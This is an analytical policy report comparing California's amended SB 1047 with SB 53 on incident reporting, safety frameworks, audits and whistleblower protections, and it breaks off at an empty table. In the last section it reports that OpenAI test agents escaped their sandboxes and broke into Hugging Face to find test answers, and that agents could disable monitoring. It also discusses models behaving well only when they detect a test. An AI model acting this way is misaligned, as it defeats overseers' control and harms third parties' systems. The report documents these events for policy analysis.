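Only the last category can cover a near miss. According to the Assembly committee, late amendments in 2025 narrowed some of the others to incidents that result in harm.

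The table applies both definitions to some hypothetical events. Under the amended bill, the event would also have had to demonstrably increase the risk of a critical harm, which leaves a company some room to argue that the event did not.

| Event | Amended bill | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Thieves copy a dangerous model but have not yet hurt anyone | Report within 72 hours | No report |
| A model escapes control and does $100 million of damage without injuring anyone | Report within 72 hours | No report, unless the deception category applies |
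| A model deceives its developer during ordinary work and so reveals a much higher catastrophic risk | Report within 72 hours | Report within 15 days |
| A model does the same in a test designed to provoke deception | Doubtful, because the test may create no real danger | No report |
| A model escapes control and kills someone | Report within 72 hours | Report within 15 days |

The difference is clearest when a model is stolen. If a foreign intelligence service copied the weights of a model that could help build biological weapons, SB 53 would not require the developer to report the theft until someone had been killed or injured. By then, the report would have lost most of its value. Under the amended bill, the developer would have had to tell the Attorney General within three days. He could then have alerted federal agencies, although the bill did not require him to.

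SB 53 sets a faster deadline for emergencies, requiring the developer to tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours when a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But a theft that has not yet hurt anyone doesn't qualify as a critical safety incident, so even this deadline doesn't apply to it.

Most incidents that fall outside SB 53 do so because they caused no death, injury or catastrophic damage. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* gives a different reason, describing the law as expressly excluding the kind of safety evaluation that OpenAI was running before the Hugging Face attack. That exclusion appears only in the law's deception category and applies only to evaluations designed to provoke deception.

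The difference between a 72-hour and a 15-day reporting deadline matters less than the difference between the definitions. An automated attack can finish in a weekend, so neither deadline would usually let the state interrupt one. A report on the third day could still help investigators preserve evidence, and other companies could look for the same weakness twelve days sooner if somebody told them about it. New York's RAISE Act, a similar state law, has the same 72-hour deadline as SB 1047, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*.

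The amended SB 1047 would have required companies to report many more events than SB 53 does, but it would have given them less immediate financial reason to comply. SB 53's fine for hiding a reportable incident applies whether or not the incident causes harm.

### What companies had promised before SB 53

Twelve developers had published safety frameworks by the end of 2025, after a 2024 international AI summit in Seoul. SB 53 therefore made an existing practice compulsory. The European Union also applies legal pressure, because developers that sign its code of practice for general-purpose AI must give its AI Office a framework that meets specified criteria.

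Stelling and colleagues graded all twelve frameworks in December 2025, weeks before SB 53 took effect. They adapted 65 weighted criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. The criteria include whether a company says how much risk it will accept, how it will search for dangers nobody has listed yet, and who has the authority to stop a project. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%.

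The table breaks down the scores. The last column shows what a hypothetical company would score if it adopted the best practices found among the twelve.

| Area | Median score | Best existing practices combined |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

The scores are low partly because companies are being compared with nuclear engineers, who have had decades to develop their methods. The grades also measure only what companies wrote down, and a company may do more or less than it promises. Companies get credit for including a commitment whether or not the commitment is good.

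The combined score of 54% is harder to explain away because every practice in it already appeared in some developer's framework. Most companies could have promised far more without inventing anything. The gap was widest in governance, where missing science is least likely to be the obstacle. The median score for having a dedicated executive in charge of risk was zero, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit.

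Many frameworks also used vague wording, saying that a company "may consider" a major step such as pausing development, or would act "as appropriate". They often left it unclear who made the final decision. Several measured a model's risk relative to competitors' models. Stelling and colleagues concluded that the frameworks may be better at helping companies improve themselves than at helping outsiders hold them to account.

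The amended bill would have made some of this harder. A protocol that said only that the company "may consider" stopping would probably not have met the requirement for objective terms that an outsider could check. The bill also required companies to specify the responsibilities of senior staff, and its four factors for judging reasonable care would have encouraged courts to compare one company's protocol with another's. A table of scores like this one would have been useful evidence for that comparison. But the bill's drafting requirements could not have created missing safeguards, and the study also found that measures against loss of control were badly underdeveloped across the industry, with most companies describing research directions rather than finished safeguards.

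### SB 53's first year

The first prominent accusation that a developer had broken its own framework came within six weeks. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that it treated as a high cybersecurity risk. OpenAI's framework called for safeguards meant to stop such models from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards, as Fortune (2026) reported.

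OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. In its safety report for the new model, OpenAI wrote that the extra safeguards were necessary only when high cybersecurity risk occurred "in conjunction with" an ability to work autonomously over long periods. OpenAI also acknowledged that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report.

Disclosure partly worked here, because it let an outside group with no legal powers compare a published promise with a product and raise a specific objection within days. But the promise was ambiguous, and OpenAI interpreted it in its own favour in a document that accompanied the release. OpenAI broke its promise only if the Midas Project's reading is right, and the penalty would then be at most $1 million per violation. Stelling and colleagues had already observed that it was legally unclear what would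 count as a violation of a company's own framework.

Under the amended bill, the Attorney General could have argued that, whichever reading was correct, a protocol open to two readings on such an important point did not let an outsider "readily ascertain" whether OpenAI had followed it. He could have asked a court to declare what the protocol required or to order the company to rewrite it. The bill would not have let him fine OpenAI for the ambiguity alone, and he would still have had to decide that the dispute was worth a lawsuit.

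Officials have shown little public sign of enforcing SB 53. Mission Local reported that at a hearing on 10 August, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) says the department is monitoring the AI industry's compliance with California laws. It names two laws on children's use of chatbots and AI toys that the department is ready to enforce, but does not name SB 53. When Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI in November, he relied on older laws.

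The public knows even less about incident reports. The California Office of Emergency Services' *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page directs developers and the public to the office's confidential portal, but doesn't give the number of reports received. SB 53 does not require the office's first anonymised summary until 2027. The portal also accepts developers' periodic summaries of the risks from using their models internally, so the state may know considerably more than it has published.

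The known incidents suggest that the reporting threshold is too high to provide much warning. Bauer-Kahan said it was "no secret" that no frontier company met the law's thresholds for an incident report when the legislature passed it. After the office decided that the Hugging Face attack was not reportable, a spokesperson told Mission Local that the law was not intended to require a report of every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. Most of what outsiders know about that attack comes from the companies involved and from investigators OpenAI allowed in. Voluntary disclosure has gaps. In September, Reuters linked OpenAI's agents to a May incident that the company had not made public.

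Ziosi and colleagues describe SB 53 as a response to an "evidence dilemma" in which legislators may lock in bad rules if they act early or leave the public exposed if they wait. SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by producing evidence for later laws, but it leaves out most near misses. These are among the most useful evidence about rare disasters because a regulator can learn from them before anyone dies. The amended SB 1047's broader definition would probably have given the state more of this evidence, starting in 2025.

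In September, Newsom asked state agencies how California could require independent verification of safety frameworks and extend incident reporting to "a range of loss-of-control incidents", according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*. Both changes would bring SB 53 closer to SB 1047, which he vetoed.

### When Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary safety framework, included a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards until 24 February 2026, when a rewritten version took effect without it. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that Anthropic would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor. The new version relies more on published risk reports and safety roadmaps.

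Anthropic, which had invested heavily in safety, gave up a demanding promise while its rivals pressed ahead. Supporters of binding rules had feared this sort of change, so it is a good test of the amended bill. Anthropic also made the change openly, and whatever criticism it expected did not stop it.

The amended bill would not have prohibited the rewrite itself. A developer that made a material change to its protocol would have had to publish the new version, with any permitted redactions, within 30 days. It would not have needed official approval or had to give a reason. SB 53 is slightly stricter because it also requires a published justification. This requirement matters because Stelling and colleagues found that companies had already weakened some commitments without clear justification, which left outsiders unable to tell a sensible update from a retreat.

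A company can avoid even the duty to justify changing its most ambitious promises by putting them in a voluntary policy and leaving them out of the document the statute requires it to publish, because the law applies only to that document. The amended bill would have allowed this too, but within limits, because it required the protocol itself to be adequate.

Those limits would have mattered more than the publication rule. Every protocol had to state the conditions for a full shutdown, which included stopping any training run. Anthropic could have changed its conditions, perhaps making them depend on what competitors were doing, but it could not have omitted them. The Attorney General could then have argued that the revised protocol no longer met the standard of reasonable care. That case would have been awkward to bring because Anthropic's previous framework had just received the highest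 score of the twelve.

The bill would have had its clearest effect on a finished model. Suppose Anthropic's tests showed that a new model could help a beginner make a dangerous pathogen and that its safeguards were not working, while a competitor was about to release a similar model. Anthropic's old pledge would have required a pause. Under the amended bill, Anthropic could have kept training and testing the model if it met its other duties. But it could not have sold the model or used it for other work inside the company while the risk remained unreasonable, and it could not have removed that restriction by changing its protocol.

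Anthropic also could not easily have argued that its competitor's model made its own restraint pointless. The bill's exclusion for readily available information applied only if people could find that information without any covered model, so a competitor's frontier model would not have counted as another source.

A court would still have had to decide what risk was unreasonable, partly by comparing Anthropic's protocol with those of its peers. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades leading AI companies, found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or abandoned promises to pause, KQED reported in July 2026. The court would therefore have had fewer examples of a stricter standard to compare with Anthropic's.

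## Whether audits and whistleblowers would have found problems in time

A published protocol shows outsiders what a developer has promised, but not whether its staff ran the promised tests, acted on the results or protected the model from theft. To check this, the amended bill would have relied on a yearly outside audit of each developer and on the developer's own employees, who see far more than an auditor but may lose their jobs for reporting what they see.

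### What the auditor had to check

The bill required the auditor to assess compliance with section 22603, which contained almost all of a developer's safety duties, from cybersecurity before training to the ban on unsafe release. The auditor also had to assess the developer's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for compliance had enough authority to enforce it.

The assessment of internal controls might have revealed the most, because outsiders usually learn how a company organises its safety work from leaks and departures. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* reports that OpenAI has dissolved three safety teams, most recently the one responsible for preparedness. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) lists several safety leaders who had recently left, including the head of safety systems. These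 changes may be harmless if other people take over the work. An auditor would have had to find out who could still delay a release and include that in the report.

The bill gave auditors access to unredacted materials "as necessary" for their task. These would have included the full protocol and test records, and probably security logs. The text included nothing about staff interviews or use of the model, so an auditor who wanted to run new tests might have needed the developer's consent.

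An auditor could honestly approve a company's conduct while an evaluator found its model dangerous, because checking compliance is different from testing the model. Suppose a company's protocol calls for biologists to make twenty attempts to get a model's help with a pathogen, and for the company to add safeguards if more than two succeed. The auditor confirms that the biologists made the attempts, that somebody recorded the results, and that the company added safeguards if it had to. The evaluator asks whether twenty attempts are enough to show much about what a determined attacker could do, and then makes more.

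The bill blurred this distinction, because section 22603 also required reasonable care and banned releases that carried an unreasonable risk. An auditor assessing compliance with the whole section would have had to judge both. Most auditors would probably have written at length about the duties they could verify and cautiously about the rest. Anthropic had raised a similar concern, warning that audits might neglect the core safety questions.

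METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the risk of people losing control of AI systems, wrote in *Clarifying METR's auditing role* that its early work on GPT-4 and Claude should not be regarded as auditing. METR did that work under confidentiality agreements, with no right to tell outsiders what it found and too little access for a proper evaluation. The developers had not formally committed to considering its findings when they decided on release. The amended bill would have given auditors a right to documents and made their reports public, but it would not have tied those reports to release decisions either.

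The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024) describes an earlier draft of the bill, from June. Under that draft, from 2028, a developer would have needed a certificate of compliance from an auditor accredited by the Frontier Model Division before using or releasing a covered model. By July the legislature had replaced the certificate requirement with a yearly audit, and the August amendments did not restore it.

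A yearly audit is a slow way to catch a dangerous release. If breaches occur at random through the year, an auditor looks for each one about six months later on average, and the bill set no deadline for publishing the report. By then, a developer that replaces its best model every few months might already be selling the successor. The bill also did not specify when in 2026 the first audit had to take place. A company that hired its auditor that December could have argued that it had complied, so some first reports might not have existed by the autumn of 2026.

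The delay would have had one advantage, since an auditor working to a yearly schedule could have spent weeks on an evaluation without holding up a product. Outside evaluators now do most of their work in the rush before a launch, when a company is least willing to wait. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes how SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biological abilities, agreed on five business days with OpenAI's Astra model and got four. According to a voluntary standard for evaluators, an independent evaluation often needs at least twenty.

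### Auditors who depend on the companies they audit

The bill required the developer to "retain" an auditor, so the developer would have chosen the firm, paid it, and decided whether to hire it again. The bill also required the audit to be independent and the auditor to be a third party, but it defined neither term. Binding rules on independence were due a year after the first audits could begin. By then, companies would already have picked their auditors and agreed on what a normal audit involved.

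The best evidence on this arrangement comes from factories. In the Indian state of Gujarat, certain industrial plants had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, and each plant chose and paid its own. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year randomised trial with 473 of these plants. About half kept the existing system. The others got a new one with four features:

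- the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random;
- a central fund paid every auditor a fixed fee;
- technicians repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements;
- in the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the existing system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, a common air pollutant. Independent measurements put the true figure at 59%. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. In response, the plants cut their pollution by a modest 0.21 standard deviations on average, with the largest reductions at the worst polluters.

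Lack of skill does not explain the false reports, because auditors who worked under both systems at the same time showed the same difference. They measured honestly when a central fund paid them and somebody might check their work. But the trial made these changes together, so it cannot show how much randomly assigning auditors would have achieved without the repeat measurements.

Under the amended bill, developers would have chosen and paid their own auditors, as factories did under Gujarat's existing system. The comparison is imperfect because a second technician can check a pollution reading by measuring the same chimney, while nobody can measure reasonable care. Published reports would also have exposed a frontier developer's auditor to more scrutiny than a firm measuring factory smoke. But honest reports changed behaviour in Gujarat partly because the regulator could shut down a plant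 that polluted heavily. In California, a report that revealed a breach would not by itself have led to a fine, so even truthful audits might have had less effect.

AI evaluators have described similar pressure. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing in October 2026 that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the laboratories so that the laboratories keep working with them, CalMatters reported. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan had heard the same from evaluators who wanted companies to let them back in, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). She asked what they were leaving out of their reports to keep that access. In the same article, Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists compares the arrangement to bond ratings before the 2008 financial crisis,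 when sellers could shop around for the rating they wanted.

Auditors that take no fees from AI companies can still face pressure from them. METR says it takes no payment from AI companies, but it has disclosed that free use of their products and access to unreleased models give it a reason to stay on good terms with them, as NPR reported. Its inquiry into OpenAI's Hugging Face incident used about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI, according to the California Senate's *California is deciding who may verify AI*. Some of METR's staff also have close personal relationships with people at the companies. METR published these facts itself, so readers can take them into account, and its report on the incident was unflattering to OpenAI.

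Early estimates of audit costs also seem low. Traders in the prediction market that Mowshowitz cited expected a complete yearly audit to be available for under $500,000. METR used $400,000 in computing credits to examine one incident, not counting salaries. A cheap audit would have been possible, but it would probably have covered only documents.

Developers would have had few firms to choose from. NPR quotes an estimate of a few dozen evaluation organisations worldwide, and people with the right expertise have often worked at the companies they would examine. Large consulting firms could fill some of the gap, but they have other conflicts of interest. Anthropic is embedding Accenture staff as evaluators, for example, while Accenture has a separate business relationship with Anthropic to promote Anthropic's tools to other companies. The amended bill did not prohibit a firm from holding both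 roles, though the rules due in 2027 might have.

The penalties for auditors would have done little to offset these incentives, even if the clause that set them had been drafted correctly. A merely careless auditor would have owed nothing, and Mowshowitz had already wondered whether some auditors would consider the fine for lying worth paying.

The state could have corrected some of this through its binding rules, which were meant to ensure the "integrity, independence, efficiency, and effectiveness" of audits. It could probably have limited how long one firm audited the same developer, banned the two from doing other business together, and required a second auditor to repeat a random sample of the work. Repeating a sample suits the bill well because developers had to record their tests in enough detail for others to repeat them. Assigning auditors at random, as in Gujarat, would have been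 harder to reconcile with a bill that required developers to hire their own.

### What other audit laws require

An Assembly committee added an audit requirement to a draft of SB 53 in 2025, with a four-year delay so that the young auditing industry could grow, but the final law left it out. Wiener predicted that audits could return under California's next governor, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026).

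California has since begun to regulate AI auditors, but it does not require developers of frontier models to hire them. SB 813, which Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, requires the Government Operations Agency to set standards for "independent verification organizations" and to certify them by 1 January 2028. AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors. From 2029, auditors covered by that law must meet independence and transparency requirements and keep their records for at least ten years (Mondaq, 2026). Newsom has moved to speed up both laws, and his expert panel has suggested that the state consider assigning auditors itself.

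Illinois, by contrast, will require audits from 2028 under Senate Bill 315, which KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* calls the nation's first law to require third-party safety auditors. The largest developers do business in both states, so most will probably need an outside audit by then even without SB 1047. If Newsom had signed SB 1047, compulsory audits would therefore have started about two years earlier, but auditors would have had no binding rules for the first of those years. The gain would have been larger if Illinois had passed its law only because California had failed to act, but nobody can establish that.

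Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Jefferson Public Radio that organisations tend to do the minimum when an assessment exists only to satisfy the law, which makes it harder for assessors to win support for deeper changes. Bauer-Kahan worried that companies might test for show, and she thought strong legal requirements could prevent it. Both may be right, since a law can force a reluctant company to open its records but also give a willing one a reason to do no more than it requires.

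### What employees could have reported

Section 22607 would have barred developers and their contractors from preventing employees from reporting concerns to the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner, or retaliating against those who did. The employee needed reasonable cause to believe that the developer was breaking its safety duties, or that an AI model of any size posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, even if the employer had broken no law.

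The table compares these protections with SB 53 and with section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code, which protected employees in every industry before and after the veto.

| | Labor Code | Amended bill | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has protection | Employees | Employees, corporate officers, and contractors and unpaid advisers who work on critical-harm risks | Employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents |
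| What they can report | Suspected breaches of the law | Breaches of safety duties, or an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Breaches of SB 53, or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk |
| To whom | Public authorities, or managers and colleagues who can investigate | Attorney General or Labor Commissioner | Attorney General, federal authorities, or managers and colleagues who can investigate |
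| Anonymous channel inside the company | Not required | Required of every developer of a covered model | Required of large developers |

The amended SB 1047 would have protected more people than SB 53 does. For example, it would have covered an engineer who runs computing clusters and notices that the model weights are poorly guarded. SB 53's special protection might not apply, because the engineer may have no formal responsibility for catastrophic risk. The engineer could use the Labor Code today, but would have to show reasonable cause to believe that the poor security breaks a law. SB 53 requires a developer to describe its security and then do what it described, so weak security that matches the description may not break any law.

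The Labor Code already protected reports of lawbreaking. The bill would have made careless security and inadequate testing unlawful, so the Code would have protected reports about them even without section 22607.

The bill's own whistleblower protections had gaps. The Attorney General could have sought the Labor Code's penalty, up to $10,000 per employee for each violation, only for retaliation that "would constitute a violation of the Labor Code". Only this bill protected employees who warned about a danger when nobody had reason to suspect a breach of the law, and an employer that punished them might have owed no penalty. The employee could still have asked a court for a temporary order, perhaps to get the job back while the case continued, and the Attorney General could have sued for an injunction or damages.

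Section 22607 also covered disclosures to only a narrow set of recipients. It did not protect an employee who went to a journalist, a member of Congress, a federal agency or an outside evaluator. It did not expressly protect frank answers to the company's own auditor either, which was odd because the bill relied on auditors to find faults. Other laws would have covered some of these disclosures.

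The bill required developers to provide an internal channel through which employees and contractors' staff could report anonymously. They needed only a good-faith belief that the developer had broken the law, made misleading statements about its protocol, or failed to tell employees about known risks. The developer had to send the person a monthly update on its investigation. At least once a quarter, it had to share every report and response with the officers and directors whom the report did not implicate. A middle manager could not have hidden a complaint for long without breaking the law, and directors could not easily have claimed later that they were never told. Anonymity would have offered less protection on a small team, where a detailed complaint often identifies its writer.

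### OpenAI's exit agreements and later disputes

A dispute at OpenAI in the spring of 2024 showed why a law might need to protect warnings about lawful conduct. In May, Vox's Kelsey Piper reported that the company had asked departing employees to sign agreements never to criticise it or mention that the agreements existed, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. The researcher Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign, although he expected to lose shares that made up most of his family's wealth. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the company had never taken back anyone's earned shares and that he was embarrassed by the provision. OpenAI soon released most former employees from their promise not to criticise it.

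In June, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were inadequate because they focus on illegal activity, while many of the risks that worried the employees were not yet regulated. They asked companies to stop enforcing agreements that forbid criticism, to create an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation, and not to retaliate against people who went public after other routes had failed. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted the letter at the start of its analysis of SB 1047 and said that the bill was meant to strengthen companies' weak obligations to share what they knew about AI's risks.

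The amended bill met the first two requests only in part, and it did not protect public disclosure. A developer could not have used an employment contract to stop someone from warning the Attorney General, but it could have asked departing staff not to criticise it in public. The text did not mention former employees, though a court might have read the ban on enforcing restrictive terms as protecting them, since exit agreements matter only after someone leaves. SB 53 leaves the same uncertainty, and Newsom's panel recommended in November 2026 that California extend protection to contractors and former employees.

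Companies can keep people quiet without formal agreements. Kokotajlo described a "chilling effect" at OpenAI on people who wanted to publish research on the risks of highly capable AI, and said its communications and lobbying staff had growing influence over what was published (Fortune, 2024). Miles Brundage, who led a team on readiness for advanced AI, left in October 2024 and said the company had increasingly restricted what he could publish (Fortune, 2024). Section 22607 would not have given either man a right to publish.

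The question came up again in October 2026, when OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Balesni said the company told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. Korbak, who had been the technical contact for METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face attack, said OpenAI gave his communication with METR as the reason. Wang said the reason she was given was access to an executive's email. OpenAI replied that all three had violated clear policies on sensitive information more than once, and that it does not dismiss people for raising concerns, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). It also cited "a significant breach of trust" in a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach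 of trust’*.

Outsiders cannot tell which account is right. Even on the researchers' account, SB 1047's ban on retaliation would not clearly have helped them, because METR is neither the Attorney General nor the Labor Commissioner. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reported that Korbak also believed he was really fired for repeatedly warning internally that the company was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. The wording of Section 22607 suggests that employees who use the internal channel are protected from retaliation, since it promises contractors' staff "the same" protections, but its ban covers only retaliation for reports to the two officials. SB 53 expressly protects qualifying reports to managers.

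A month later, California sued OpenAI and accused it of discouraging employees from speaking up about safety, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*. OpenAI contests the allegation. If the state proves it, that will strengthen the case for a statutory channel that employees can use without their managers' approval.

### How often employees speak, and why

Employees uncover a substantial minority of corporate wrongdoing. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed about one in six, and auditors about one in ten. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners' *Occupational Fraud 2024* found a wider gap in cases that mostly involved people stealing from their employers. Tips exposed 43% of those frauds, with just over half of the tips coming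 from employees, while external audits exposed 3%.

Both studies count only frauds that somebody eventually discovered. In *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (2023), Dyck, Morse and Zingales estimated how many stay hidden by studying former clients of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that collapsed in 2002. Those companies had to hire new auditors and faced unusually close scrutiny from people with strong reasons to look for old problems. The results implied that only about a third of corporate frauds come to light in normal times. This suggests that ordinary audits miss many frauds, but also that a new auditor with a strong reason to search can find what the previous one missed.

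Money affects whether people report wrongdoing. In American health care, employees who expose fraud against the government can receive a share of what it recovers. The 2010 study found that employees exposed 41% of the health care frauds in its sample, compared with 14% in other industries. Reporting fraud also puts employees' jobs at risk. Of the employees the researchers could identify by name, 82% said they had lost their job, left under pressure or seen their duties change significantly as a result.

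SB 1047 offered whistleblowers no reward, and a $10,000 penalty for retaliation is tiny compared with what a senior researcher could lose. If the bill had promised whistleblowers 15% of the penalty, one whose report led to a $100 million fine would have received $15 million, perhaps enough to make up for losing shares in an AI company. But because developers generally owed fines only after harm or an imminent threat, the reward would have encouraged few people to report a danger early.

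AI companies may produce more willing whistleblowers than other industries, since many of their safety staff took the job because they feared a catastrophe. William Saunders, a former OpenAI employee who had signed the June letter, testified at a Senate hearing on 17 September 2024 (Hendrix, 2024, *Transcript*). Two years later, lawmakers from both parties responded when the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon announced that he was leaving the industry and accused Anthropic and OpenAI of racing ahead irresponsibly (The Straits Times, *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers’ safety warnings*). Both men spoke without SB 1047, but the bill would have mattered more for someone who wanted to stay in the job and give the state a specific fact, such as a failed test.

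Internal channels seem to help too. *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stubben and Welch, 2020) found that American companies whose employees reported more problems internally later faced fewer lawsuits and smaller government fines. This is a correlation, and well-run companies may simply encourage both reporting and good conduct, but it suggests that regular complaints are usually a better sign than silence. An auditor assessing a developer's controls could have asked how many reports the anonymous channel had received and what happened to them.

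### Faults that nobody inside had noticed

Auditors and employees would have been good at finding different problems. The table gives a rough judgement for some typical failures, assuming a competent auditor and at least one employee willing to speak up.

| Failure | Yearly audit | Employee |
|---|---|---|
| The developer skipped a required test | Likely to find it, perhaps months later | Likely, and sooner |
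| Staff falsified a test result | Unlikely, unless the auditor repeats the test | Likely, if a colleague knows |
| The tests were too easy to reveal a danger | Only if the auditor judges their quality | Likely, if the testers had doubts |
| Managers pressed staff to approve a launch | Unlikely to appear in documents | Likely |
| Monitoring did not cover some AI agents | Likely, if the auditor examines the system | Likely, if researchers noticed |
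| The model had a dangerous ability that nobody had tested for | Unlikely | Unlikely |
| The model behaved well only when it detected a test | Unlikely | Unlikely, without other warning signs |

Employees have the advantage in most rows, especially where the problem is something people said or decided. The advantage of audits is that they take place regularly, even if everyone inside is loyal, frightened or mistaken. An auditor might also have used an employee's complaint to decide where to look, and officials might have taken a complaint more seriously if an audit supported it.

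Auditors and whistleblowers cannot report an event that nobody has detected, but they can expose the weakness that kept it hidden. According to the California Attorney General's complaint, OpenAI claims it learned that it had lost control of its agents only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. If so, no employee could have reported the escape before then. But NPR reports that OpenAI later admitted it had not monitored its agents in ways its researchers considered important. Those researchers could have reported this gap before any agent escaped, and an auditor who asked what the monitoring covered could have found it.

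Such weaknesses are becoming harder to see. METR's president, Chris Painter, told senators in September 2026 that people often cannot supervise agents in detail because the agents do too much, too fast, so companies use AI systems to watch other AI systems (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*). According to the Associated Press, the state also says in its complaint that OpenAI found that agents it had deployed internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. If an agent deletes the record of what it did, the auditor receives an incomplete log and staff have no reason to report a problem.

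The same problem affects tests. NPR reported that the OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam has warned that models are becoming so aware of their situation that evaluators are losing the ability to assess how they behave when they believe nobody is watching. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, another safety group, is less worried about current models and sees fairly strong evidence that they do not cheat on tasks to pursue goals far beyond those tasks. But if a future model successfully hid its behaviour, the developer could run every test in its protocol, record the results accurately and pass its audit, and no employee would have anything to report.

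## How the amended bill would have applied to the AI agent attacks of 2026

In 2026, AI agents (models that use computer tools to carry out long tasks on their own) broke out of tests at several companies and into other organisations' systems. The bill's clauses can now be applied to real events, whereas in 2024 opponents could call its concern about uncontrolled AI hypothetical.

### What happened

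OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could hack. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which it also sold to customers, and the other was a research model that it never meant to release. OpenAI (2026) explained in its first disclosure that it had switched off the filters that normally stop its models from carrying out attacks, so that the test would show their full ability. The agents worked in closed test environments with no direct internet access. They got out, guessed that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, and broke in to look for them.

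In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Greenblatt (2026) counts about 1,200 agents in separate test environments between 7 and 13 July. About 700 of them joined the attack, Mission Local reported. Hugging Face's investigators recovered about 17,600 actions, and the activity inside the company's systems lasted roughly two and a half days, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. OpenAI acknowledges in its technical report that agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face said the only customer content the agents reached was five datasets that seemed to relate to hacking tests.

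Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first, stopped it on its own, and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI got in touch the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July an alert led OpenAI's security staff to suspicious activity inside their own network, and a day later they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored elsewhere. Willison (2026) points out in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI learned it was responsible when it asked for the credentials to be cancelled and heard that they already had been. OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

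OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to investigate only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Mission Local reported that the two groups also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well the company had investigated the problem.

Other incidents came to light later. The California Attorney General alleges in his complaint that OpenAI's agents also targeted foreign government databases containing sensitive health information. IBTimes UK describes a related allegation that OpenAI's models accessed non-public data from Australian government websites in June. The access reportedly involved a portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI reportedly learned of it in August and told the Australian government in September.

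Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April, Anadolu Agency reported. Meta disclosed a similar breakout at about the same time, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

None of these events was a critical harm under the bill, since no account of them describes casualties or damage anywhere near $500 million. The Hugging Face attack did resemble one kind of critical harm, in which a model acts with little human oversight and does something that would be a crime if a person did it. Knowingly breaking into someone else's computers is a crime in California, but the attack did too little damage to meet the bill's definition. These events can therefore show how the bill's requirements would have applied, such as who would have had to report what and when,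 but not whether the bill would have stopped a catastrophe.

### The bill applied clause by clause

Wiener told Mission Local that he believed SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face attack because it gave the state several ways to act, but he did not go through the bill's clauses in the article. The verdicts in the table are interpretations of the enrolled text. They rely mainly on the companies' own accounts of the attacks and assume that the legislature had not amended the text since 2024.

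| Question | Verdict | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
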